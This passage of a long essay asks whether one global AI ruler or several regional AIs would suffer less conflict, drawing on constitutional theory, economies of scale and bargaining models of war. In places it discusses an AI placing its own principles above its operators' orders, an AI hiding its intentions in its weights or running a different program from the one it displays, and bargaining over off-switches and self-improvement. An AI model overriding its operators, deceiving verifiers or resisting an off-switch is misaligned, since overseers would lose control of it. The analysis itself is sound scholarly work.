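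Tyranny and stagnation give people reasons to revolt, and a government that has stopped adapting may eventually lose the ability to keep order. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years before breaking into competing states would have ruled for only a small part of the time life on Earth has left.

### Could a constitution restrain the ruler?

The political theorist Daniel Deudney and his co-author Devanshu Singh treat superintelligence as a constitutional problem. In earlier work, Deudney argued that people need protection from both anarchy and unlimited hierarchy, and that republics provide it by making the holders of power restrain each other. A global AI would move the world away from anarchy and towards unlimited hierarchy. The constitutional answer would be to divide the AI's powers before it takes over. One part might make rules, another command the weapons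 and a third inspect the other two.

*The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay about constitutions for AI, traces this idea to Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC. He thought Rome was stable because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each obstruct the others, so anyone trying to take complete control would meet opposition. But within about a century of his death, Rome had gone through several civil wars and was becoming a monarchy. Its armies were more loyal to their generals than to the constitution.

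Deudney and Singh compare a superintelligence's powers to those traditionally ascribed to gods. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on their essay to argue that no effective limits on such power seem credible. If there are none, it says, the best people could hope for is an enlightened despot. It also suggests that a superintelligence should obey moral or constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as soldiers should refuse illegal commands. This would make a coup harder, because the plotters would need the AI's help, but it would give the AI the final say on what the constitution means.

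If a global AI is divided into parts that each have their own weapons, the parts can resist one another, but by Wendt's test they are then several rulers, who could fight. If only one part has weapons, the others may be unable to stop it. A partial solution is to give every part a veto over shared weapons, so that the weapons work only when all the parts agree. This makes abuse less likely, but it also makes the system more likely to be paralyzed in an emergency. If each of three parts independently and wrongly refused 5% of the time, the system would fail to act in about 14% of real emergencies.

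In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that advanced AI could push societies towards a "despotic Leviathan", a state that watches and controls everyone, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that has lost its authority to private groups with powerful AI of their own. Strong protection against one may bring the other closer. A global AI weakened to prevent tyranny might be unable to stop a war between its provinces.

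### Peace by consent and peace by suppression

People may be peaceful because they accept their ruler or because they are afraid to fight it, and from the outside the two can look the same. Suppose that rebels would gain *B* if they won and lose *L* if they failed. Revolt is worth the risk only if their chance of winning is greater than

*L* / (*B* + *L*).

If people under a fairly popular ruler could gain only 10 units by revolting and would lose 100 by failing, they would gain on average only if their chance of winning were above about 91%. The threshold is the same under a hated ruler if people could gain 100 units but would lose 1,000. If a fault then disabled most of the ruler's weapons and cameras, so that people would lose only 10 units by failing, the threshold would fall to 50% under the popular ruler and 9% under the hated one. Peace based on fear may therefore hold as well as peace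 based on consent for centuries and then fail much faster.

Supporters of a global AI can reply that its weapons and cameras might never fail. Human dictators depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse to fire on a crowd, change sides or go on strike. An AI with robot soldiers and automated factories would not depend on them, and it might discover a conspiracy before the plotters had agreed on a plan. A revolt would have almost no chance of success, so hardly anyone would attempt one. If that is right, a single ruler would prevent conflict within its borders as well as war between rulers.

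The reply holds only if the enforcing machines never turn on each other. Surveillance of the population does not prevent a coup by the people who run the surveillance, or a split between two copies of the AI that each command half the robots. Such a split could even be deadlier under the strongest enforcement, since each side would start with an automated army.

It also concedes that people might have every reason to revolt. A world without revolts could still have killing. When a ruler kills people who cannot fight back, UCDP records the deaths as one-sided violence rather than battle deaths, so a comparison of wars alone would miss them.

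A regional AI could also make revolt hopeless by using the same cameras and robots on its own population. A neighbour might arm the rebels, but they would still face an automated army. If AI enforcement can suppress revolt anywhere, both arrangements could have little internal conflict, and a global AI's remaining advantage would be that it has no neighbours to fight.

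## Whether a central AI gains from scale

If one global AI could run the world's economy at a lower cost than several regional AIs could run its parts, separate regions would fall behind and have a reason to join it. An economy of scale is a fall in the cost per unit as an organisation grows, and a diseconomy of scale is a rise. Human organisations have both. A large car company can make cars more cheaply than a small one, but no company has grown until it made everything.

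### The argument from loyal copies

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that AGI would remove most of the diseconomies of scale and leave the economies in place. He begins with the reasons companies gain from size. Some costs are fixed. A railway, for example, has to lay its track whether it carries ten passengers or ten thousand. Networks also become more useful as more people join them. Mergers between monopolies can help too. If a steel monopoly charges a car monopoly more than the steel costs to make, the car company buys less steel and makes fewer cars than would maximize their combined profit. Once they merge, one division can supply the other at cost.

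Companies still stop growing, because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. Wei Dai thinks many of these costs are agency costs, which arise because the people who carry out orders have their own aims. For example, a manager may hide bad news to protect a promotion, so the head office has to pay auditors. In the discussion below the post, Dai explains that different aims also keep information hidden between buyers and sellers. A monopolist that knew the most each customer would pay could charge each one a penny less and sell to everyone. But customers have reason to understate that amount, so some sales that would benefit both sides never happen.

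Copies of one AGI would have nearly the same aims, so they could expect honest answers from each other. The same would hold for different AIs that all faithfully served one person. A company staffed by such AIs could grow far larger than any human company. Looking only at output, Dai sees no reason why one AGI should not control everything. He expects some countries to realise this, put all their productive resources under one AGI and outcompete countries that refuse.

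Centralisation would first produce regional AI authorities, each running its own economy. A single global authority would follow only if the gains from scale continued beyond the size of a country, or if the first country to centralise got far enough ahead to absorb the rest. Countries with similar AIs may all conclude that a single system is best and centralise at about the same time, so that none gains on the others. Economies of scale would then enlarge an existing lead but not create one.

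A reader of the post pointed out that Bostrom had already made much of the argument in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom notes that the parts of an AI system, unlike human workers, need not have preferences that differ from the system's. A project run by an AI could therefore grow without the usual inefficiencies. It could also keep its secrets, since it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe.

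### Shulman's superorganisms

In an earlier version of this argument, Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines emulations, software that copies a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. Human workers get tired, bored and distracted, but an employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times on any task that takes less than about an hour. The employer could also try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best and delete the rest.

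Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of copied emulations that put their shared aims above their own survival and so, unlike most people, would not object to being deleted. In a competitive market, superorganisms could outbid more self-interested emulations for the computers that both need to run on. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them, especially if economies were doubling every few weeks.

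Shulman also describes a way to keep copies from drifting apart as they learn from different experiences. Each copy would work for a short time before a new copy of the same saved state replaced it. Billions of such copies could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy that all held the same views. But no copy would remember much. A local governor that was reset every week would have to relearn its province from written records, or else the government would have to accept some drift.

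Wei Dai thinks AGI could support larger organisations than brain emulations could. The best emulated surgeon and the best emulated engineer would probably come from different people, so an organisation of emulations would have to choose between skill and shared values. Copies of one AGI might learn different trades while keeping the same aims.

### Costs that loyalty does not remove

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher summarising the post for a newsletter, found the argument compelling for human-level AGI that does what its overseers intend. But he doubted that agency costs were the whole problem. When he worked in large companies, his aims didn't conflict with the company's, but its plan was too large and complicated for him to understand. Loyal AIs might find it just as hard to explain such a plan to each other.

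A small calculation shows how much the remaining costs matter. Suppose a company has a fixed cost of 10,000 to divide among *n* workers, and coordination costs each worker *c* × *n*. The total cost per worker is then

10,000/*n* + *c* × *n*.

If *c* is 1, this is lowest with 100 workers. If shared aims removed 99% of the coordination costs, *c* would be 0.01 and the best size would be 1,000 workers. The company would be ten times larger, but still far smaller than the whole economy. These numbers are invented. The limit disappears only if the coordination cost per worker stops rising as the company grows.

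Dai replied that it could stop rising. He borrowed an idea from Hanson, in which each division works like a separate company and a chief executive steps in only where divisions could gain by cooperating. Merging would then add some benefits and few drawbacks. Shah objected that divisions might lose the pressure of competition, since each could become the only supplier in its field and nobody could tell whether a rival would do better. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts and close if it lost money, though he granted that its benefits to other divisions might be hard to judge.

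By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that agency costs outweigh the others. Dai still had some doubt because Hanson had said that even agents with identical values might coordinate poorly. Dai had asked Hanson why but got no answer.

One possible reason a central AI would not gain from scale comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. His *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues that a central planner could never collect the knowledge an economy depends on, because much of it concerns temporary local circumstances, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine. Prices let people use this knowledge without sending it to anyone. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users buy less, even if they don't know why it is scarce.

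An AI could collect far more information than the planners Hayek had in mind, but the amount to collect would also be far larger. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a speculative timeline of AI's effects on American institutions, describes sensors in the early 2030s producing more than 10^20 bits of data a second. If the links to a central AI could carry 10^15 bits a second, it would receive at most one bit in 100,000. It would have to work from summaries or leave most decisions to local copies of itself.

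A single global AI could leave decisions to local copies, keeping final authority but rarely using it. But this reduces the advantage of having a single ruler, because a regional AI could use the same local knowledge just as well. The global AI would then have an advantage only on matters that cross regional borders.

Signal delay matters less, at least on Earth. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message to the other side of the planet and back takes about a fifth of a second. That is too slow for a centre to direct the defence of a computer network under attack, but fast enough for taxes, trade and law. Delay would matter more for a colony on Mars, because a message there takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way.

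Uniformity could also slow invention, because copies of one system might all miss a solution that an AI with a different design might find. The AI researcher Eric Drexler expects a collection of specialised AI services to do much of the work that others expect a single AGI to do. Shah pointed out that Dai's argument would not hold in that case, because services built for separate tasks could have conflicting aims. Dai thought this would pressure people to replace the services with one AGI. Shah replied that the services might still be easier to build.

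### Falling costs between organisations

Cheaper coordination does not necessarily make organisations larger. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that a company grows until doing one more task itself would cost as much as paying somebody else to do it. AI could lower the cost of managing workers, which would favour larger companies. It could also lower the cost of finding suppliers, writing contracts and checking that others keep them, which would favour smaller ones.

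The Foundation for American Innovation expects the second effect to break up governments that fail to adapt. Its example is taxis. Cities once licensed them because passengers could not judge an unknown driver. Apps then let passengers rate drivers and see the price in advance, and in New York taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. In the timeline, private companies, neighbourhoods and cities use AI to take over policing, courts and schools in the same way, until America is divided into many small jurisdictions.

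Like Dai, the Foundation expects agency and monitoring costs to collapse, but it predicts fragmentation, while Dai predicts centralisation. Their predictions differ because Dai compares AIs that all have the same aims with people whose aims differ, while the Foundation assumes that organisations with different aims will also find it much easier to deal with each other. How much easier depends on whether they can enforce their agreements. Companies can rely on a court for this, but regional AIs have no court above them. Dai's argument may therefore be stronger for relations between rulers than between companies.

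Shah also objected that laws already stop companies from gaining too much power. He saw no strong reason to expect those laws to disappear, so he worried more about governments that escaped their voters' control. Dai thought competition between countries would weaken such laws if they held an economy back. He recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when it looked as if the Soviet economy might overtake theirs. He also took that episode as a warning against predictions based on theory, including his own.

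Shah then asked what countries compete for, since a country with an inefficient economy does not vanish. Dai answered that they compete for power, prestige and, in the end, a share in deciding what happens to the universe. Countries that fell behind would survive but have little influence. Inefficiency alone would therefore not remove a regional AI authority. A poor region could stay independent for centuries unless a richer one decided to take it over.

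### Sharing a model without sharing a ruler

The most obvious economy of scale in AI is that training a model is expensive and copying it is cheap. Suppose training a model costs 100 units and running it costs 50 in each of four regions. Training a separate model for each region brings the total to 600, while a global AI that trains one model and runs it everywhere costs 300. But four independent regions could share one model for the same 300, so the saving doesn't require a single ruler.

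A region that bought its ruling AI from a neighbour would have to trust it, though. It might worry that the model was secretly loyal to the seller, or that the seller would stop supplying improvements during a crisis. If the regions did not trust each other enough to share, a global AI would save them 300 units. The importance of that saving depends on the size of their economies. If each region produced 10,000 units, it would be less than 1% of world output, which seems a poor reason to give up independence.

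The same reasoning applies to ordinary goods. *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2004) points out that a country's borders limit its market only if it cannot trade across them. Luxembourg, with fewer than 500,000 people, was the richest country per head in 2000. Singapore, with 3 million, had the fastest growth in income per head between 1960 and 1990. Of the five most populous countries, only the United States was rich.

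In their model, output per head in the long run is proportional to

*w* + (1 − *w*) × *S*,

where *S* is the country's share of the world and *w* measures openness to trade, from 0 for none to 1 for trade without any barriers. A region with a quarter of the world and no trade would produce only 25% as much per head as a unified world economy. At an openness of 0.5 it would produce 62.5% as much, and at 0.9 it would produce 92.5% as much. Trade can therefore replace most of the benefit of size, although people trade more within countries than across borders even where there are no tariffs. Different languages, currencies and laws may explain part of that gap, and AI translators and lawyers might narrow it.

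How open trade is depends partly on politics. Small countries depend on foreign markets and so have more reason to keep trade free. Alesina and colleagues think the world could therefore settle into either a few large, fairly closed economies or many small, open ones. Regional AIs that expected war might refuse to rely on each other for chips or food, and each would then gain more from conquering a supplier. The economic case for a global AI is therefore strongest where the regions already distrust each other.

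More trade has not always led to more countries. The number of countries rose from 76 in 1946 to 193 in 2002 while trade was expanding, as the model predicts. But Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016) report in *Globalization and Political Structure* that the number fell from 125 to 54 during the first wave of globalisation, from 1830 to 1914.

### How many governments would be best?

In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore argue that larger countries can spread the cost of government over more taxpayers. But their people have more varied preferences, so more of them live under policies they dislike.

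The model puts the world's population evenly along a line of length 1. People who live near each other on the line also want similar things. Each country has one government, in the middle of its territory, which costs *k* however many people it serves. Its public goods, such as courts and a currency, are worth *g* to somebody right beside it, and they lose a share *a* of that value for each unit of distance. With *N* countries of equal size, the average person is 1/(4*N*) from the government, so the total cost is

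*kN* + *ga*/(4*N*).

This is lowest when

*N* = √(*ga*/4*k*).

If *ga* is 64 and *k* is 1, the best number of governments is four. Four governments cost 4 to run, and unsuitable policies add a loss of 4, for a total of 8. A single world government would cost 1 to run, but unsuitable policies would add a loss of 16, for a total of 17. Eight governments would cost 8 to run, and unsuitable policies would add a loss of 2, for a total of 10.

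People who could redraw their own borders would create more countries than this. A person on the border is twice as far from the government as the average citizen and has the most to gain from a closer one. Those who leave raise taxes for those who stay, but they have no reason to consider this. The stable number is √(*ga*/2*k*), or about 5.7 in the example, so the world would have five or six countries, although four would be best. Payments to people near the border could persuade some of them to stay.

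AI might lower both costs. It could lower *a* because a global AI could adjust its rules to each town and answer complaints at once. It could also lower *k*, since a small country could use AI tax collectors, clerks and judges without paying salaries. The results depend on which cost falls further.

| Effect of AI | Best number | Stable number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5.7 |
| *a* falls to a quarter | 2 | 2.8 |
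| *k* falls to a quarter | 8 | 11.3 |
| Both fall to a quarter | 4 | 5.7 |

If *k* stayed the same, *a* would have to fall below an eighth of its original value before one government was better than two. Reducing *k* might be easier, since automating an office is a more familiar problem than satisfying people who disagree. Two provinces that share a currency cannot have different interest rates, and the world cannot have both a strict and a lax emissions policy at once. But *k* could also rise if each region had to train its own ruling AI because it didn't trust anyone else's. So the model does not show whether AI would favour more governments or fewer.

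Later work has also weakened the conclusion that people left to themselves create too many countries. *Globalization and Political Geography* (Etro, 2003) lets voters decide how much their government spends. Countries are then too small if the government mostly provides things people could buy for themselves, such as medicines and schoolbooks, but they can be too large if it mostly provides things like defence. *Country size and publicly provided goods* (Staal, 2006) allows both the cost and the value of public goods to increase with a country's size, and finds that countries are too small under some rules for secession but not under others.

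### Rulers who need not please anyone

An AI ruler might not let people vote on borders at all. Alesina and colleagues consider rulers they call "Leviathans", who want as much revenue as possible and only have to keep a share *d* of their subjects content enough not to rebel. With free trade, and in the same notation as before, the number of countries is then

√(*d* × *ga*/2*k*).

If Leviathan rulers have to satisfy half of their subjects, the example has four countries, which is also the best number. It has two if they have to satisfy only an eighth, and one if they have to satisfy about 3%. They choose larger countries because they can ignore the people on the edges, who dislike the government most.

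This may be the model's most important result for AI, because a ruler with automated police might not have to satisfy anybody. Such a ruler could prefer a world state even if it served people badly. The number of rulers would then depend less on how efficiently an AI could govern than on how much its subjects could resist. A world united this way would contain many potential rebels, because the people its ruler ignored would still want to leave.

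Competition might restrain such rulers, at least while they still needed people's work. An Independent Institute review of Alesina and Spolaore's work argues that their model leaves out this competition. Small countries and free trade make governments compete for capital and citizens, which gives them a reason to improve their laws.

### When the danger of war decides the number

A world government would need no defence against foreigners. Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, build this saving into their model. People meet in random pairs and divide something valuable, with an average stake of *e* each. Fellow citizens always divide it equally. So do foreigners, unless they come into conflict, which happens with probability *p*. Each person's share then depends on how much their country has spent on defence compared with the other person's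 country. "Conflict" here covers everything from war to hard bargaining over trade. The number of countries becomes

√((*ga* − *pe*)/2*k*).

With *ga* at 64 and *k* at 1, the number falls as *pe* rises. It is 5.7 when *pe* is zero, four when *pe* is 32, two when *pe* is 56 and one when *pe* is 62. People accept a government that suits them less if it protects them from enough danger.

Defence also costs less per head in larger countries. In a country with a fraction *s* of the world's population, each citizen pays *pe*(1 − *s*)/2 for defence. That is 0.375*pe* with four equal countries, 0.25*pe* with two and nothing with one. All the spending is wasted, because equal countries arm equally and each person ends up with the same share as if nobody had armed. A global AI would save the whole amount, even without loyal copies or clever planning.

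In Alesina and Spolaore's model, fellow citizens never come into conflict, so the model cannot show whether a global ruler would face less conflict overall. They note that including the cost of keeping order at home would not change their results if that cost rose in proportion to a country's size. If it rose faster, it would be another reason to keep countries small. A global AI that had to station troops in every province might save little by being larger.

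In the model, making conflict between foreigners less likely can increase the total amount of conflict. People feel safer in small countries, so large ones break up and more meetings are between foreigners. Suppose the chance of conflict when people from different countries meet falls from 60% to 50%, and this causes two countries to become four. With two countries, half of all meetings are between foreigners, so 30% of meetings lead to conflict. With four, three-quarters are between foreigners, so 37.5% do. Alesina and Spolaore had the end of the Cold War in mind, when the danger of a war between the superpowers fell but local conflicts continued. Similarly, making regional AIs less hostile to each other could allow more of them to exist and lead to more conflicts in total, though perhaps smaller ones.

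### Scale in fighting

All these savings concern the cost of governing. Size can also help win wars, and there its advantage may be much greater. Lanchester's law, by which doubling an army can quadruple its fighting strength, comes from a model in which every unit on one side can fire at every unit on the other, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are still firing. The larger side loses fewer units and also started with more, so its advantage keeps growing. If the two sides are equal in quality and fight until the smaller is destroyed, a side that starts with strength *A* against *B* finishes with

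√(*A*² − *B*²).

A side twice as large as its enemy therefore wins with about 87% of its strength left. If the soldiers had fought in single combat and killed each other one for one, the larger side would have only half left.

The outcome also depends on whether the smaller regions fight separately or together. In the earlier example, four regions have 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the world's power. If the largest fought the others one at a time, it would have 31 of its 40 points left after the first war, 24 after the second and nearly 19 after the third, and it would rule the world. If the other three fought together, they would destroy it and keep about 45 of their 60 points.

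An attacker can win even if it is badly run. If a ruler twice the size of its neighbour wasted a tenth of its strength through clumsy administration, it would still win and keep 83% of the rest. It would have to waste half before the two were equal. Regions could therefore lose their independence even if central rule saved nothing or made everyone poorer.

*Optimal size of nations and organizations* describes how this could make states too large. Each state wants to be larger than its rivals because size helps in war, so they all keep growing until the difficulty of running a state that large outweighs the military benefit. On this account, the great empires could conquer others and collect tribute but were often bloated and inefficient internally. The Foundation for American Innovation's timeline also separates governing from fighting, with AI breaking up weaker governments from within and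 stronger states then using AI to conquer them.

Loyal copies might add to an attacker's advantage. Shulman imagines a war in which one side can destroy the other with a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace the lost copies once it had built new computers, so the threat of retaliation would deter it much less. The copies' loyalty would also make a superorganism easier to trust under some conditions. Shulman suggests that two superorganisms could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams, whose members would return to a saved state after each visit so that they could not carry secrets home.

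Lanchester's law assumes open combat in which the larger side can use all its forces at once. It fits much worse at a mountain pass or a narrow network connection, where a defender would face only part of the attacking force at a time. The law also leaves out distance and nuclear retaliation, either of which might protect a region from an attacker twice its size.

Hanson notes that rivals normally replace organisations that decay. A conqueror that took every region would have no rivals, so it could remain too large until a province managed to break away.

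## Whether AI rulers could bargain instead of fighting

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so if two rulers could foresee how a war would end, both would do better to agree on roughly that outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, says the central puzzle about war is that even leaders who weigh the likely losses and risks sometimes fight. Anarchy, distrust and the gains from conquest can explain why a ruler would threaten its neighbour, but not why the two fail to find a settlement that both prefer.

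### The deals that war leaves open

Suppose two regional AIs dispute a territory worth 1. Each has an equal chance of winning all of it, and fighting would cost each of them 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each, so both prefer any split that gives the first AI between 0.4 and 0.6. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If *p* is the first AI's chance of winning, and the costs of war are *c*₁ for the first and *c*₂ for the second, the range runs from

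*p* − *c*₁ to *p* + *c*₂.

A stronger ruler gets a better deal, but there is still a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. If the first AI had a 90% chance of winning, it would insist on at least 80% of what was in dispute, and its neighbour would accept the rest, up to 20%, rather than fight.

Both sides can gain from a deal even when conquest would be profitable. In the earlier example of a conqueror that could use 90% of what it took, war would bring the attacker an average profit of 22, while its neighbour could expect to lose 80. Both would do better if the neighbour handed over 25 to be left alone.

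Fearon assumes rulers would prefer half the prize to an even chance of all or nothing, but an AI might not. Suppose its makers gave it a project that needs nearly all the world's resources, so that it values a share *x* at only *x*². Half the territory is then worth 0.25 to it, less than the 0.4 it expects from war. If both AIs are like this, no split will satisfy them. They could still toss a coin for the whole territory, which would be worth 0.5 to each if the loser accepted the result.

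The damage from war also has to fall on whoever decides whether to fight. A ruler that ignored its people's deaths would have less reason to avoid war. If the damage to each AI were only 0.01, the range of deals both would prefer to war would shrink to between 0.49 and 0.51, and a small misjudgement could lead them to miss it.

Fearon gives three reasons why rational rulers might fail to reach a deal. They may have secrets and reasons to lie about them, they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal, or they may be unable to divide what they are fighting over. He doubts that the third reason is often the real cause.

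### Secrets and bluffs

If each of the two AIs thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 0.55 from war after subtracting its cost of 0.1, and no split can give both that much. A deal exists only if the two AIs' estimates of their own chances add up to less than 1 plus the combined costs, or 1.2 in this case. Rulers can be badly wrong and still avoid war if their estimates agree. If both believed the first AI had an 80% chance of winning, when the true figure was 50%, they would settle on a split that gave it between 0.7 and 0.9. Regional AIs trained on the same data might make the same mistakes, and these shared mistakes would add little to the risk of war.

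Fearon argues that fully rational rulers with the same information would reach the same estimate of each side's chances in a war, so a lasting disagreement must come from something that only one side knows. Sharing that information could be dangerous. In 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about how its army had improved. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and revealing the plan of attack could have ruined it. A regional AI that had found a flaw in its neighbour's air defences would face the same problem, because the neighbour would repair the flaw once told.

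Rulers may also hide how much a war would hurt them. Suppose the first AI can make one demand, which its neighbour must accept or fight. The first AI knows that their chances of winning are equal, but not whether war would do 0.1 or 0.4 of damage to the neighbour, which are equally likely. The neighbour would accept a demand for 0.6 in either case, but a demand for 0.9 only if the damage would be 0.4. Demanding 0.9 still brings the first AI 0.65 on average, because it gets 0.9 half the time and 0.4 from war the other half. It therefore does best to demand 0.9 and accept an even chance of war. Asking the neighbour how much damage it expects wouldn't help, because it would say the lower figure whether or not that was true.

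A ruler can make its threats believable by doing something a less determined ruler would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but this can start a war. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected Russia to bluster and gave the warning little weight.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects AI to make such misjudgements more likely. He uses Fearon's theory to study a war between AIs and people, but several of his reasons also apply to a war between AIs: test scores are a poor guide to the chance of winning a war, nobody has a record of such wars to learn from, and AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations. He also worries that people and AIs would analyse evidence differently and decide at very different speeds, but two AIs of similar design might not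 differ in these ways.

### Reading each other's code

AI rulers might settle some of these doubts by inspecting each other's programs. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a game in which each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the others before choosing.

Suppose two regional AIs each get 3 points if both hold back from arming and 1 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If they can't read each other's programs, each does better by arming whatever the other does, so both arm and get 1. Now suppose each submits a program that reads the other's program, holds back if the two are identical, and arms otherwise. The programs match, so both AIs hold back and get 3. An AI that submitted any other program would face an armed neighbour and get at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, and Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

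The programs need to meet only once, and no court has to enforce the deal. The result holds for any number of players. If one of four regions submits a different program, the other three regions' programs all punish it. Human alliances are weakened when members leave the punishing to others, but here a region could do that only by submitting a different program itself. The proof considers only one cheat at a time, however, so two regions that cheated together might still gain.

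An exact match is a demanding condition, because a harmless difference in a variable's name would make both AIs arm. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run each other to see what they would do. Two programs that behave alike then get the same treatment, even if their code differs. If each program always ran the other before deciding, neither would ever finish. One solution is for each program to hold back without running the other 1% of the time, and otherwise to copy what the other does in the simulation. The chain of simulations would then end after about 100 steps on average.

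These games leave out secrets, one of the two obstacles to bargaining that Fearon describes. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* includes them, and lets a program reveal what it knows only if the other program meets its conditions. Under such an arrangement, Japan could in principle have shown Russia its war plan on condition that Russia would concede territory if the plan was good and would not use what it learned to prepare. An AI could make such a promise by building it into its code.

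The rulers could also give their secrets to a neutral program that compared them and announced only each side's chance of winning. But even the odds could help a region work out what its neighbour was hiding. A region that expected a 50% chance and learned it was 20% would know that its neighbour had found a weakness, and would start looking for it.

### Proving which program is running

In Tennenholtz's model, players hand their programs to one computer, which runs them all. Rival regions would have their own computers, so a ruler could display a peaceful program while running a different one. It might also show its real program but hide a second AI that controls its missiles. Code reveals little about how many missiles a ruler has, so the rulers would also need to inspect each other's factories and bases.

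The problem exists on a small scale today. *Safety cases we can check together* notes that outsiders cannot independently verify a laboratory's safety tests or confirm which system they cover. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial of a possible remedy, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer. The enclave starts only once both parties have approved what it will run, and they decide beforehand who receives the results. The design should let an evaluator approve code without reading it and still know that the code cannot leak the evaluator's questions. But rebuilding the model entirely from public components proved too much work, so some code stayed secret and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted".

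The parties in that trial wanted it to succeed. Regional AIs preparing for war would have much more to hide, and each would also have to trust the chips, which one of them might have made. Even if a ruler could prove which program it was running, its neighbour might not understand the program. A modern AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers set by training, and reading them does not plainly reveal what the model will do. The neighbour might interpret them better than human researchers can, but the ruler might also be better at hiding its intentions in them.

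### Deals that the stronger side would break

Rulers with no secrets can still fail to make peace if one of them will later gain by breaking the deal. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and uses it to explain preventive war.

Suppose two regional AIs divide a prize of 1 in each of two periods. One is growing stronger and makes the offers. A war now would decide who gets the prize in both periods, and each side would lose 0.1 per period from the fighting. The declining side has an 80% chance of winning now, but only a 20% chance in the second period. War now gives it 2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.4. Under peace, the rising side can offer it the whole prize in the first period, but will offer only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 in the second, because the declining side could get no more than that by fighting then. The most the declining side can count on from peace is therefore 1.1, so it fights now.

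A deal that gave the declining side 1.5 and the rising side 0.5 would leave both better off than war, which gives the rising side only 0.2. But the rising side would have to hand over half the prize in the second period, when nobody could force it to. The declining side fights because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if, as Fearon emphasises, it expects no attack.

If the declining side's chance of winning falls only from 60% to 40%, war gives it 1.0 and peace can give it up to 1.3, so the two sides can reach a deal. But this depends on how far ahead they look. If they divide the prize over ten periods, and the fall happens after the first, war gives the declining side 5.0 and peace at most 3.7. An AI that planned for centuries might therefore fight over a change in power that a president facing an election in four years would tolerate. A slower fall is safer.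 If the same fall were spread evenly over the ten periods, peace could give the declining side up to 5.3, which is more than it would get from war.

| Fall in the declining side's chance of winning | Periods | War now gives it | Peace gives it at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 20%, after the first period | 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | War |
| 60% to 40%, after the first period | 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Peace |
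| 60% to 40%, after the first period | 10 | 5.0 | 3.7 | War |
| 60% to 40%, evenly | 10 | 5.0 | 5.3 | Peace |

Fast AI growth makes large, sudden shifts in power more likely. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such shifts between AIs and people. AI models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. They sometimes abruptly gain an ability they lacked entirely. AI can also help improve AI, which speeds up progress. Goldstein considers abrupt gains especially dangerous, citing later work in which Fearon argues that rational rivals may still be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift.

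Growth in capability affects the risk of war between regional AIs only if it is uneven. If two AIs both became ten times more capable, neither would necessarily become more likely to win. The risk rises when one region makes a breakthrough that the other cannot soon copy. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to states that fear a rival will build superintelligence first, and predicts that commitment problems will add more to the risk than secrets will.

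The rising side could prevent the war by giving up some of its future strength. In the first example, if it slowed its growth so that its neighbour's chance fell only to 50%, peace could give the neighbour 1.4, as much as war. If it grew any more slowly, the neighbour would do better from peace. Fearon describes a similar practice in European diplomacy, in which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities. Regional AIs could also share a breakthrough or transfer chips, although a ruler would first have to admit to the breakthrough.

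An AI might also be able to bind itself to a deal. If the rising side could prove that its program would hand over half the prize in the second period, its neighbour could get 1.5 from peace and would have no reason to attack. But the program would have to stay unchanged until then, and once the rising side was stronger, both it and any government that controlled it would have a strong incentive to rewrite the program.

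Sometimes rulers bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939, Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Goldstein sees the same problem in deals about whether an AI may improve itself or must have an off-switch, since each would change who could win a later conflict. According to Fearon, such a dispute leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession changes the odds a great deal. Regional AIs could hand over chips a few thousand at a time and watch what happened, but because an off-switch either works or doesn't, they couldn't concede it gradually.

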